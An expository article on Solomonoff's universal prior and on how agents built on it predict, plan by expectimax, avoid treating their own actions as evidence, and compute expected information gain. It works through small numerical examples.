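# Expected information gain under Solomonoff's universal prior

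## Solomonoff induction and the universal prior

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. It forecasts the next item in a sequence of data by averaging the forecasts of every hypothesis that a computer program can express, with more weight on hypotheses that have shorter programs. Ray Solomonoff introduced it in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). No computer can carry out the method exactly, so researchers use it as an ideal to compare practical methods with, and as the foundation for theories of ideal agents.

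An agent with such a predictor can also use it to plan its own learning. For any plan, the predictor gives the probability of each possible result, and Bayes' rule gives the beliefs the agent would hold after seeing that result. The plan's expected information gain is the average size of the change from the agent's current beliefs to these new ones. Every step of the calculation depends on the prior, the weights the hypotheses carry before any data come in.

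### Averaging over hypotheses

Take first a predictor that only watches. It sees a string x of 0s and 1s and has to give a probability for the next symbol. A Bayesian predictor does this with a list of hypotheses, which the literature calls environments. In this simple setting an environment ν is a rule that gives every string x a probability ν(x). Each environment has a positive weight w(ν), the weights add up to at most 1, and the predictor's own probability for x is the weighted average, or mixture:

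ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), summed over all environments ν

The forecast for the next symbol a is then the ratio ξ(xa) / ξ(x).

Suppose the list has two entries, a fair coin and a device that prints only 1s, each with weight 1/2. The string 111 has probability 1/8 under the coin and 1 under the device. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability its environment assigns to the data, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. This gives the device a posterior weight of 8/9 and the coin 1/9. The forecast averages the two environments' predictions using these weights, without choosing between them, so the probability of another 1 is 17/18.

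Bayes' rule does not specify which environments belong on the list or what weights they should start with. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) explains the problems with the usual choices. Equal weights are impossible on an infinite list, because each weight would have to be zero. A uniform density over the share of black balls in an urn gives probability zero to the hypothesis that all the balls are black, and that probability stays zero however many black balls are drawn. Solomonoff's solution follows Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the data, so no environment may have weight zero. It also adopts Occam's preference for simple explanations by giving less weight to environments as their complexity grows.

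### Random bits through a universal machine

Solomonoff's 1964 paper offered four models of induction and, as he acknowledged, few rigorous results. One model was Bayesian and based the prior probability of a sequence on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print it. The modern version uses a monotone Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads its program bit by bit from a one-way input tape, writes to a one-way output tape that it cannot correct, and has another tape for scratch work. Such a machine is universal if it can imitate every other monotone machine after reading a prefix that describes that machine. Theorists choose one universal machine as the reference machine and measure all program lengths on it.

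Now fill the input tape with coin flips. Most of the programs that come up this way do nothing useful, but a few print something orderly. The universal probability of x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, and 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance that the coin flips spell out p. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) defines a program p as minimal for x if the machine has read exactly p when it writes the last bit of x. This prevents double counting, since the machine has already written x before it reads any bits that follow p on the tape. If x has three minimal programs, of 3, 5 and 5 bits, then M(x) is 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32, or 3/16, and the shortest program contributes two thirds of it.

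Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive the same formula by treating all programs of some large length L as equally likely. A core program of length ℓ(p) can be followed by any padding, so it has 2^(L−ℓ(p)) versions among the 2^L programs, a share of 2^(−ℓ(p)). Shorter programs get larger shares because they leave more room for padding, so a preference for simplicity emerges without being assumed. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor. That seems a little strong, because treating the programs of one particular machine as equally likely is itself a choice, and another machine would give different shares.

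A sum over deterministic programs can also represent random processes. For example, suppose a program of c bits copies the rest of the input tape to the output. Every string of n bits then has a minimal program of c + n bits, made of the copying program followed by the string, and this adds 2^(−c) · 2^(−n) to M. Together, these contributions are the fair-coin distribution multiplied by 2^(−c). Troiani and Murfet use the term "samplers" for programs of this kind, which read some code first and then use the remaining bits as a source of randomness.

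### Complexity and the second form of the prior

The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on the reference machine. A string of a million 1s has a complexity of perhaps a hundred bits on an ordinary machine, enough for a short loop and the number one million. A sequence of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits. Changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. The complexity of an environment ν, written K(ν), is the length of the shortest program that specifies how to calculate ν's probabilities.

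The definition of K uses programs that mark their own end, so that no valid program is the beginning of another. It follows, by a result called Kraft's inequality, that the numbers 2^(−K) add up to at most 1. They can therefore serve as weights, and they give the second form of Solomonoff's prior:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

The natural class to sum over would be all computable probability distributions, and Hutter notes that Solomonoff's 1964 paper studied that mixture. However, no algorithm can list the members of this class. Leonid Levin, in work with Alexander Zvonkin in 1970, solved this problem by enlarging the class slightly to all lower semicomputable semimeasures. "Lower semicomputable" means that some program can compute estimates that never decrease and that converge to the value, though there may be no way to compute how close a given estimate is.

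A semimeasure is like a probability distribution, except that the probabilities of the continuations x0 and x1 may add up to less than the probability of x. The mixture has to include semimeasures because some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing more, and no algorithm can identify all such programs in advance. If ν(x) is 0.50, ν(x0) is 0.30 and ν(x1) is 0.15, then the remaining 0.05 is assigned to neither continuation, and this gap can be interpreted in more than one way.

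So there are two constructions, one from coin flips and one from an explicit list of weighted environments. Theorists had long known that each is at least a constant times the other, for every string. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved something stronger. Every program that makes the universal machine print anything consists of an index, which names some monotone machine, and an input for that machine. If one groups the sum for M by index, each group becomes a weight, 2 to the minus length of the index, times the probability that the named machine prints x on random input. Those output probabilities range over exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures. M is therefore already a mixture of the second kind. In the other direction, Wood and colleagues take any such mixture with lower semicomputable weights and build a universal machine whose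 M is equal to it. (The empty string is a harmless exception in both directions.)

The two constructions thus define the same family of priors. For a fixed reference machine, however, M and the mixture with weights 2^(−K) are only guaranteed to agree within a constant factor, and their predictions from a short string can differ. The error bounds below hold for both, with an extra constant for M.

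### Entropy, KL divergence and the error bound

An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. The entropy of a distribution is its expected surprise, Σ p · log₂(1/p). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a forecast Q from a true distribution P is Σ P · log₂(P/Q). It is the average extra surprise from expecting Q when P is true. If a forecaster gives 90% to heads and the coin is fair, the divergence is 0.74 bits per toss. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the forecast is even, the divergence is 0.53 bits per toss.

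With these in hand the central guarantee takes only a few lines. Let μ be the environment that really produces the data, and suppose that it is somewhere on the list. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of the terms is w(μ) · μ(x). Hence, for every string x,

ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x)

This property is called dominance. Dividing and taking logarithms gives log₂(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/w(μ)) for every string that μ can produce, however long. Now average the left-hand side over all strings of length n, each with its true probability. The result is the KL divergence of the mixture from the truth over n symbols. Since the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols, the logarithm splits into a sum with one term for each symbol, and the average of the term for symbol t is the expected KL divergence between the true forecast and the mixture's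 forecast at that moment. So

expected KL error at step 1 + step 2 + … + step n ≤ log₂(1/w(μ))

With the weights of the universal prior, the right-hand side is K(μ) bits, which does not depend on n. The total expected error therefore stays bounded however long the sequence runs, so the forecasts must converge on the true probabilities. Hutter states the bound with natural logarithms, as K(μ) ln 2. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected squared differences between M's forecasts and the true probabilities also have a finite sum, below K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant.

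If the true environment has a complexity of 20 bits, its prior weight is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The total expected error over the infinite future is still at most 20 bits. Over the first thousand symbols, the expected error averages at most 0.02 bits per symbol. The expected number of steps at which the error exceeds 0.1 bits is at most 200.

If the true environment is deterministic, a predictor that always picks the symbol with the highest probability under the mixture makes at most 20 errors in total. Each error means the mixture gave the true symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so the mixture's probability for the string so far falls by at least half. By dominance, that probability never drops below 2⁻²⁰. Hutter's earlier paper *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives the general form of this limit on errors, log₂(1/w).

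The posterior weight shifts toward the true environment as symbols are observed. Suppose that the main alternative is a fair coin with a complexity of 5 bits, whose prior weight is 32,768 times larger. Each new symbol has probability 1 under the true environment and 1/2 under the coin, so each symbol halves the ratio of the coin's weight to the true environment's. The two weights are equal after 15 symbols. After 25, the true environment's weight is 1,024 times larger than the coin's.

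Choosing a different prior brings essentially no improvement. Hutter shows that any other prior that a short program can specify leads to a bound at least as large, apart from a constant, and that for most environments a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable. A prior built for one particular problem can rank the right answer near the top from the start, but building it requires knowledge that had to be acquired beforehand.

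### What the guarantee leaves open

The bound limits the total but doesn't determine how it is spread over time. After a sequence of n 1s, M assigns a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)) to the next symbol being a 0, which is higher when n has a short description. In Rathmanner and Hutter's example, M therefore gives a higher probability to the sun failing to rise after 1,000,000 sunrises than after 982,093. They find some sense in this, since things do sometimes happen at round numbers. The practical effect is tiny because the probabilities for all n have a finite sum.

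The total bound can also be far too pessimistic. Hutter gives the example of a source that repeatedly sends the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The bound is then about a million bits, although anyone would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times. A finer bound covers future errors after n observations. It replaces K(μ) with the complexity of μ given what the predictor has already seen, plus K(n). For the repeated picture, this sum is small after one viewing, because the first picture accounts for most of the million bits.

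All of this rests on a larger assumption, that μ is on the list. For the universal prior, this means the source must be computable, so that some program can calculate its probabilities to any accuracy. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a very weak demand, since every known physical system seems to meet it. It is harder to meet when the world contains other predictors of the same ideal kind, because these are not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) treats this case. It has to widen the class of hypotheses with special constructions to ensure that the truth is among them, a requirement economists call a "grain of truth".

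M has a weaker guarantee when the source may not be computable. For any source, its total expected error exceeds that of any computable mixture predictor by at most that predictor's complexity, plus a constant. Suppose, for example, that a coin's bias is an incomputable number. No environment in M's mixture has exactly that bias. But Laplace's rule, which gives the next head a probability of (h+1)/(n+2) after h heads in n tosses, is a simple program that learns the bias well, and M's total expected error exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a fixed number of bits. Troiani and Murfet extend this kind of comparison to a broad class of statistical models with continuous parameters. For each model, they construct a single machine whose output probabilities stay within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's, regardless of the amount of data. M dominates that machine as it does any other.

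M is not computable. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this from dominance in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. If a program could compute M, a second program could use it to print a sequence with a 0 wherever M gives the next 1 a probability above 1/2, and a 1 otherwise. M gives each symbol in this sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so its probability for the first t symbols is at most 2^(−t), which shrinks towards zero as t grows. But the sequence is computable, so it has some fixed positive weight in M, and M's probability can never fall below that weight, which is a contradiction.

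A computer can approximate M(x) from below. It runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a running total each time a minimal program p finishes printing x. The total converges to M(x), but we can't generally compute how far below M(x) it still is. Forecasts are harder to approximate because each one is a ratio of two such totals, and an increase in the denominator lowers the forecast.

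## Predicting the results of actions

A passive predictor forecasts a single stream of data, but an agent has to forecast what would follow each action available to it, including the actions it does not take. This requires a relatively small change to the mathematics, in which each hypothesis takes the agent's actions as inputs and gives probabilities for what the agent observes in response.

### Environments with inputs

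At step t the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ. The percept is an observation and, in many models, also a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and outgoing data packets, and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. The history h is the record of all actions and percepts so far. In general the agent cannot replace the history with a shorter summary, because an environment may respond to something the agent did a thousand steps earlier.

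A policy π is a rule that chooses an action for every history, possibly at random. An environment ν gives the probability ν(e | ha) of each percept e after history h and action a. The probability of a run of percepts is the product of the probabilities at each step. For two steps,

ν(e₁e₂ ‖ a₁a₂) = ν(e₁ | a₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂)

The double bar separates the percepts, which have probabilities, from the actions, which are only inputs. A percept may depend on present and past actions but not future ones.

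The mixture has the same form as before:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

With the weights 2^(−K(ν)), this is the universal mixture for agents. The construction from random programs also works for agents. The universal machine reads a program from one tape and the agent's actions from another, and it must print each percept before it reads the next action. One then sums 2^(−ℓ(p)) over the programs p that output the given percepts in response to the given actions.

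For planning, the step-by-step form is more convenient. The predictive distribution averages the environments' forecasts with the current posterior weights, and Bayes' rule updates the weights once the percept arrives:

ξ(e | ha) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | ha)

w(ν | hae) = w(ν | h) · ν(e | ha) / ξ(e | ha)

### Three environments and two actions

In a small example, an agent has two actions, LOOK and FLIP, and each returns a 0 or a 1. There are three possible environments. LOOK always returns 0 in the always-0 environment, always returns 1 in the always-1 environment, and returns the result of a fair coin toss in the random environment. FLIP returns the result of a fair coin toss in all three. The environments have prior weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which correspond to complexities of 1, 2 and 2 bits.

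The agent predicts that LOOK will return 0 with probability 1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 + 1/4 · 1/2 = 5/8. Suppose it plays LOOK and sees a 0. Following Bayes' rule, it multiplies the weights by 1, 0 and 1/2 to get 1/2, 0 and 1/8, then divides by 5/8 to get the new weights 0.8, 0 and 0.2. The probability it gives to a second LOOK also returning 0 is then 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 1/2 = 0.9.

| Environment | Prior weight | Chance that LOOK returns 0 | Weight after LOOK returns 0 | Weight after LOOK returns 1 |
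|---|---|---|---|---|
| always-0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| always-1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| random | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 1/3 |

Whatever FLIP returns, the update halves all three weights and rescaling restores them, so the agent learns nothing from the percept about where it is.

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) points out that it is easy to make the mistake of applying the prior weights afresh at every step. The prior is over whole environments, so this would generally give a different model. The mixture's probability that two LOOKs both return 0 is 5/8 · 0.9, or 9/16. Using the prior weights at both steps would give 25/64, which is what an agent would predict if it expected never to learn from what it sees.

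### Planning by expectimax

An agent with these forecasts can work out the best plan by alternating two operations. It takes the maximum where it will have a choice and the average where the environment will respond. This procedure is called expectimax. For two steps, with rewards r₁ and r₂ included in the percepts, the value of the best plan is

max over a₁ of Σ ξ(e₁ | a₁) · [ r₁ + max over a₂ of Σ ξ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · r₂ ]

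where the outer sum runs over e₁ and the inner sum over e₂.

The calculation starts from the last step. Suppose a 1 is worth one point and a 0 is worth nothing. If the agent begins with LOOK and sees a 1, the chance of another 1 from LOOK is 2/3 + 1/3 · 1/2, or 5/6. This is higher than FLIP's 1/2, so the agent would LOOK again. If it sees a 0, LOOK has only a 0.1 chance of returning a 1 next time, so the agent would switch to FLIP. The first LOOK returns a 1 with probability 3/8, so starting with LOOK is worth 3/8 · (1 + 5/6) + 5/8 · (0 + 1/2), or 1 point. Starting with FLIP is also worth 1 point, because the agent gets 1/2 on average, learns nothing, and still has FLIP as its best second action, which adds another 1/2 on average.

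So the two openings tie over two steps. LOOK loses 1/8 of a point at the first step, and the agent recovers it at the second by using what it has learned. With a third step, LOOK is ahead, 1.625 points to 1.5. The gain comes entirely from choosing the second action after the first percept. A fixed plan to LOOK and then FLIP is worth 7/8 of a point, and a fixed plan to LOOK twice is worth 3/4.

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is this planner with the universal mixture as its model and reward as its goal. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines it as the optimal policy in the mixture environment ξ. Since the future has no fixed end, AIXI usually discounts later rewards so that their total stays finite. The planner can then stop at a finite depth with little loss. If each step has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, everything more than 44 steps ahead makes up less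 than 1% of the total weight. Searching 44 steps ahead by brute force is still far from feasible, since even with two actions and two percepts, ten steps can unfold in over a million ways.

AIXI is optimal only in a narrow sense. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every environment, but no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior. This is close to true by definition, and how much it matters depends on the prior. Leike gives examples of priors that stop AIXI from exploring at all.

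Expectimax can use any quantity that depends on the history in place of the rewards r₁ and r₂. The forecasts and posterior weights do not depend on the agent's goal.

### Why a choice is not evidence

In the formulas above, the weights change when a percept arrives but not when the agent acts. Suwandi explains that the agent chooses its action based on the history, without knowing which environment is the true one. The probability of the choice is therefore the same under every environment, and it cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the weights.

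The problem arises when a model predicts actions as well as percepts, as a sequence predictor does when trained on records of someone else's behaviour. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains this with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it, and the model learns from watching the expert. The model describes the expert perfectly, and when the expert reaches for box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there.

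Now let an agent use this model to act, without being told where the prize is. The model gives each box a probability of 1/2, so the agent picks one at random, say box 1. If it then updates on "box 1 was chosen" just as it would for the expert, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. It would have become equally certain about box 2. The true chance of a prize is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, and its source is one factor in Bayes' rule. Let θ be the location of the prize, a the choice and o what the agent finds. Then

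treating the choice as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

treating the choice as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and "do" is the standard notation in the theory of causation for setting a variable from outside. The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert, who knew θ, would have made this choice, because the agent chooses without knowing θ.

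The mistake would be especially damaging for an agent that acts to gain information. The agent has one bit of uncertainty about the prize, and the faulty update removes that bit as soon as the agent picks a box, before it has opened anything. The agent would therefore treat picking at random as a perfect experiment.

The same thing can happen less obviously in the three-environment example. Suppose the hypotheses also predict the agent's behaviour, and the always-1 hypothesis gives LOOK a probability of 1 while the other two give it 1/2. An agent that counted its own choice of LOOK as evidence would move its weights from 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and its probability of seeing a 0 would drop from 5/8 to 1/2, even though it had observed nothing new.

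Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, derived the correct rule from a design problem. A designer has a list of possible environments and a suitable controller for each, and wants a single agent whose behaviour stays as close as possible, in average KL divergence, to that of the right controller. Their first attempt is an ordinary Bayesian mixture over the controllers, which goes wrong in the way described because it updates on its own actions.

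To fix this, Ortega and Braun imagine a statistician who draws a simulated data point from her own model. She would never add it to her data, since it only reflects what she already believes. But suppose the source she is studying then produces a real observation that depends on the simulated point. She has to condition on the point when she evaluates the observation, but leave out the probability of the point itself. Treating past actions this way gives the design problem exactly one solution, which they call the Bayesian control rule. The agent updates its weights on the environments only when an observation arrives. To act, it draws an environment at random according to those weights and does what that environment's controller would do.

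*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) applies the rule to a universal prior over programs that generate entire interactions, including the actions. The probabilities these programs assign to actions help determine what the agent does next, but they are not used in the update. An AIXI-type agent doesn't need this correction because its environments don't assign probabilities to actions.

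Intervening requires some causal knowledge. If someone placed the prize in whichever box the agent chose, the choice would determine where the prize is, and conditioning on it would be right. Ortega and colleagues note that one can't tell this case from the original using the joint probabilities alone.

### Agents that predict themselves

Treating actions as interventions assumes that a choice is connected with the rest of the world only through its effects. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, examine what happens when the assumption fails. They suppose that a hidden state s of the world influences both the agent's action and the percept that follows. There are then two candidate forecasts:

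evidential: P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

causal: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

The sums run over the hidden states. The only difference is whether the action changes the agent's belief about s.

One example favors causal agents and another favors evidential agents. In the first, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and the agent has to decide whether to pet a kitten. An evidential agent refrains because petting would be a sign of infection, even though it can't infect anyone. In the second, Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. Evidential agents take only the closed box and usually become rich. Causal agents take both, reasoning that their choice can't change what is already in the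 closed box.

Meulemans and colleagues base their theory of agents on the evidential view. Their hypotheses are "universes", each of which assigns joint probabilities to the agent's actions and percepts. The agent combines all the universes in a single mixture, which it updates on its own actions as well as its percepts. To choose an action, it uses the mixture to predict the percept given each possible action, then plans with those predictions by expectimax.

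Predicting with a joint mixture can change an agent's choice when the world contains similar agents. Suppose two exact copies of an agent each have to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its action as an intervention holds its forecast of the copy fixed, and defects. In a joint mixture, choosing to cooperate moves weight towards universes in which the copy cooperates too, so cooperation can have the higher expected value. The agent can also use its knowledge of itself to predict others. When its hypotheses include the true universe, its forecasts of itself and of the other agents converge on the truth.

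Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior alone favours this kind of reasoning. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the same code can describe both similar agents. They prove that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

For this approach to work, the mixture must give every action a positive probability after every history, or the forecasts for some actions are undefined. It must also give positive weight to the universe that contains the agent, which requires the special constructions mentioned earlier. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows that a plain Solomonoff mixture over actions and percepts can fail even in a very simple environment, where each percept just repeats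 the agent's action. For some incomputable sequences of actions, this joint mixture never reliably learns the pattern. The action-conditional mixture always learns it, because it gives that environment a fixed positive weight whatever the actions are.

Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether an agent planning with the joint mixture would ever choose such awkward actions. As a partial remedy, they rescale the forecasts at each step to add up to 1. The joint mixture then learns every deterministic environment, but the random case remains unsolved.

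A third design, Self-AIXI, predicts its own behaviour but keeps two separate mixtures, one over policies and one over environments. It updates the policy mixture on its actions and the environment mixture on its percepts, so it can learn what it tends to do without treating its own behaviour as evidence about the environment. It plans only one step ahead and relies on its predictions of its own behaviour for later steps. Kim and Lee prove that Self-AIXI comes arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour in the long run, without the strong extra assumptions of the earlier proof.

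Treating actions as interventions seems the safer default for an agent choosing experiments, because it guarantees that the agent's beliefs change only when it observes the environment's response. The joint mixture requires extra conditions, which are worth accepting when the agent has reason to think that others decide as it does.

### What the agent never tries

Solomonoff's error bound applies to agents almost unchanged. Any policy multiplies the mixture's probability for a history and the true probability by the same factor, so the total expected error is still at most log₂(1/w(μ)) bits, where μ is the true environment.

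In the example, suppose the always-1 environment is the true one and the agent plays LOOK at every step. Its first forecast gives the true percept a probability of 3/8, an error of 1.42 bits. The second gives it 5/6, an error of 0.26 bits, and the third gives it 9/10, an error of 0.15 bits. The total error approaches 2 bits but never exceeds it, because the true environment has a prior weight of 1/4.

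But the bound counts only forecasts for actions the agent takes. If the agent plays FLIP forever in the same environment, its forecasts are perfect from the start, because every environment gives each result of FLIP a probability of 1/2. The total error is zero, which satisfies the bound, but the weights stay at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. After a million steps, the agent still gives LOOK a 5/8 chance of returning 0, when the true chance is zero.

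Leike proves the corresponding result for rewards, called on-policy convergence. For any policy, the mixture's estimate of the policy's future reward converges, with probability 1, to the true value in whatever environment the agent is in. The result does not establish whether another policy would have done better.

A short-sighted agent can get stuck this way even though it always picks the action with the higher expected reward. If a 1 is worth a point and the agent plans only one step ahead, it expects 1/2 point from FLIP and 3/8 from LOOK, so it plays FLIP. It learns nothing from the percept, so it makes the same choice at every later step. In the always-1 environment, it estimates FLIP's value accurately but averages half a point per step forever, when LOOK would have earned a full point every time.

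Ortega and Braun face the same obstacle in asking whether their rule converges on the right controller. Two hypotheses may agree about one region of the world and differ about another. While the agent stays in the first region, no evidence can separate them, and a brief excursion may end before the agent reaches the place where they differ. To prove convergence for finite lists of hypotheses, Ortega and Braun therefore have to assume that whenever two hypotheses are indistinguishable in this way, their controllers end up acting alike.

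An agent can sometimes learn about an action without taking it. If FLIP returned 1 slightly more often in the always-1 environment than in the other two, a long run of FLIPs would gradually reveal what LOOK does, because each hypothesis connects the results of the two actions. The prior determines which such connections exist and how much weight they carry. A trained approximation of the mixture lacks even this basis for predicting untried actions. Suwandi shows that a predictor with the lowest possible training error has to agree with the ideal mixture only where there was training data. Elsewhere its predictions could be anything, and a planner will favor actions for which they happen to be too optimistic.

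The simplest way to extend the guarantee to an untried action is to take it occasionally. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, has a small fixed probability at each step of picking its action at random. It predicts its future reward directly from the history and the action it is considering, without modelling the environment. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings and provided its hypotheses include the truth about its own returns, AIQI's expected reward eventually comes arbitrarily close to the best achievable. No deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can achieve this in every environment. However, AIQI's random choices don't depend on what is left to learn. In the example, it would go on trying LOOK at random long after the answer was clear, and if LOOK turned out to be the better action, it would keep making random FLIPs from which it could never learn anything.

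## Defining and calculating expected information gain

To explore more efficiently than by choosing actions at random, an agent needs to estimate in advance how much it would learn from each action. Expected information gain is such an estimate.

### The definition

Suppose the agent has history h, takes action a and receives percept e. Its weights on the environments move from w(ν | h) to w(ν | hae). The information gain is the KL divergence between the two sets of weights, with the new weights in the role of the true distribution:

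IG(e) = Σ w(ν | hae) · log₂( w(ν | hae) / w(ν | h) ), summed over environments ν

Before acting, the agent doesn't know which percept it will get. It therefore averages over percepts, using the mixture's own forecast:

expected information gain of a = Σ ξ(e | ha) · IG(e), summed over percepts e

The agent with the two actions LOOK and FLIP gives the always-0, always-1 and random environments weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If LOOK returns 0, the weights become 0.8, 0 and 0.2, and the information gain is 0.8 · log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.25), or 0.478 bits. If LOOK returns 1, the weights become 0, 2/3 and 1/3, and the gain is 1.082 bits. The mixture gives the percepts 0 and 1 probabilities of 5/8 and 3/8, so the expected information gain of LOOK is 0.704 bits. FLIP never changes the weights, so its expected gain is zero.

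The order of the two distributions matters. When LOOK returns 0, the weight of the always-1 environment drops to zero. If the new weights come first, that environment contributes nothing to the sum, because 0 · log 0 is taken to be 0. If the order were reversed, its term would be infinite, and the agent would value any chance of ruling out even one unlikely environment above everything else it could learn.

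The expected gain of 0.704 bits depends on the agent's beliefs as well as on the action. If the agent is in the always-1 environment, its first LOOK will return 1 and yield 1.082 bits, while in the always-0 environment it will yield 0.478 bits. An agent with a poor prior can misjudge how much it will learn, just as it can misjudge a reward.

### From single experiments to the universal prior

The idea comes from the statistician Dennis Lindley, who applied Claude Shannon's information theory to experiments in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). Lindley's measure compares a prior distribution over an unknown parameter with what the experimenter would believe after the experiment. He intended it for designing experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. He also showed that some pairs of experiments can be ranked without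 choosing a prior. For example, LOOK is always at least as informative as FLIP, because FLIP teaches nothing under any weights. According to *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010), statisticians now widely use Lindley's measure to construct priors and statistical models as well as to choose experiments.

Unlike Lindley's experimenter, an agent carries out a long series of actions, and an early action can affect what later ones reveal. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) asked in *Planning to Be Surprised* how such an agent should act to increase its knowledge as quickly as possible. Their agent has a prior over an unknown quantity θ that fully describes the environment, and a rule that predicts each observation given θ, the history and the action. It can learn only about differences in θ that affect these predictions. For example, if θ is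 a number and the predictions depend only on its sign, the agent can learn only the sign.

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) goes further by treating the environment itself as the unknown, drawn from any countable list. It focuses on the list of all computable stochastic environments, with a prior based on Solomonoff's. The formula for the gain is the same, but the sum over environments is now infinite, which causes problems in calculating how much there is to learn in total.

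### Three equivalent expressions

The expected gain has three other forms, each useful for a different purpose. To keep the formulas short, hold the history and the action fixed. Write w(ν) for the current weight of an environment, w(ν | e) for its weight after percept e, and ν(e) and ξ(e) for the two forecasts. Bayes' rule then reads

w(ν | e) / w(ν) = ν(e) / ξ(e)

so an environment's weight grows by exactly the factor by which its forecast beat the mixture's. Bayes' rule also gives ξ(e) · w(ν | e) = w(ν) · ν(e), which turns the definition into one double sum:

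G = Σ w(ν) · ν(e) · log₂( w(ν | e) / w(ν) ), summed over environments and percepts

Split the logarithm into log₂ w(ν | e) minus log₂ w(ν), and collect the terms. The result is the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs:

G = H(w) − Σ ξ(e) · H(w after e)

where H stands for entropy. In the example, the weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 have an entropy of 1.5 bits. After LOOK returns 0, the entropy is 0.722 bits, and after it returns 1, it is 0.918 bits. The average is 5/8 · 0.722 + 3/8 · 0.918 = 0.796 bits, so the expected fall is 1.5 − 0.796 = 0.704 bits. FLIP leaves the entropy at 1.5.

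Alternatively, use Bayes' rule to replace w(ν | e)/w(ν) with ν(e)/ξ(e) before splitting the logarithm. This gives the entropy of the mixture's forecast minus the average entropy of the environments' forecasts:

G = H(ξ) − Σ w(ν) · H(ν)

For LOOK, the mixture's forecast of 5/8 and 3/8 has an entropy of 0.954 bits. The forecasts of the always-0 and always-1 environments have zero entropy and the random environment's has 1 bit, so the average is 1/4 · 1 = 0.25 bits. Subtracting this from 0.954 again gives a gain of 0.704 bits. For FLIP, the mixture's forecast and every environment's forecast have an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. FLIP's outcome is harder to predict than LOOK's, but the gain is 0 because knowing the true environment wouldn't help predict it.

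Finally, make the same replacement but leave the logarithm whole, and group the sum by environment:

G = Σ w(ν) · KL(ν, ξ)

Here KL(ν, ξ) is the divergence of the mixture's forecast from ν's, assuming ν is true. For LOOK, it is log₂(8/5) = 0.678 bits for the always-0 environment, log₂(8/3) = 1.415 bits for always-1, and 0.047 bits for the random one. Weighting these by 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 gives 0.704 bits. For FLIP, all three divergences are zero.

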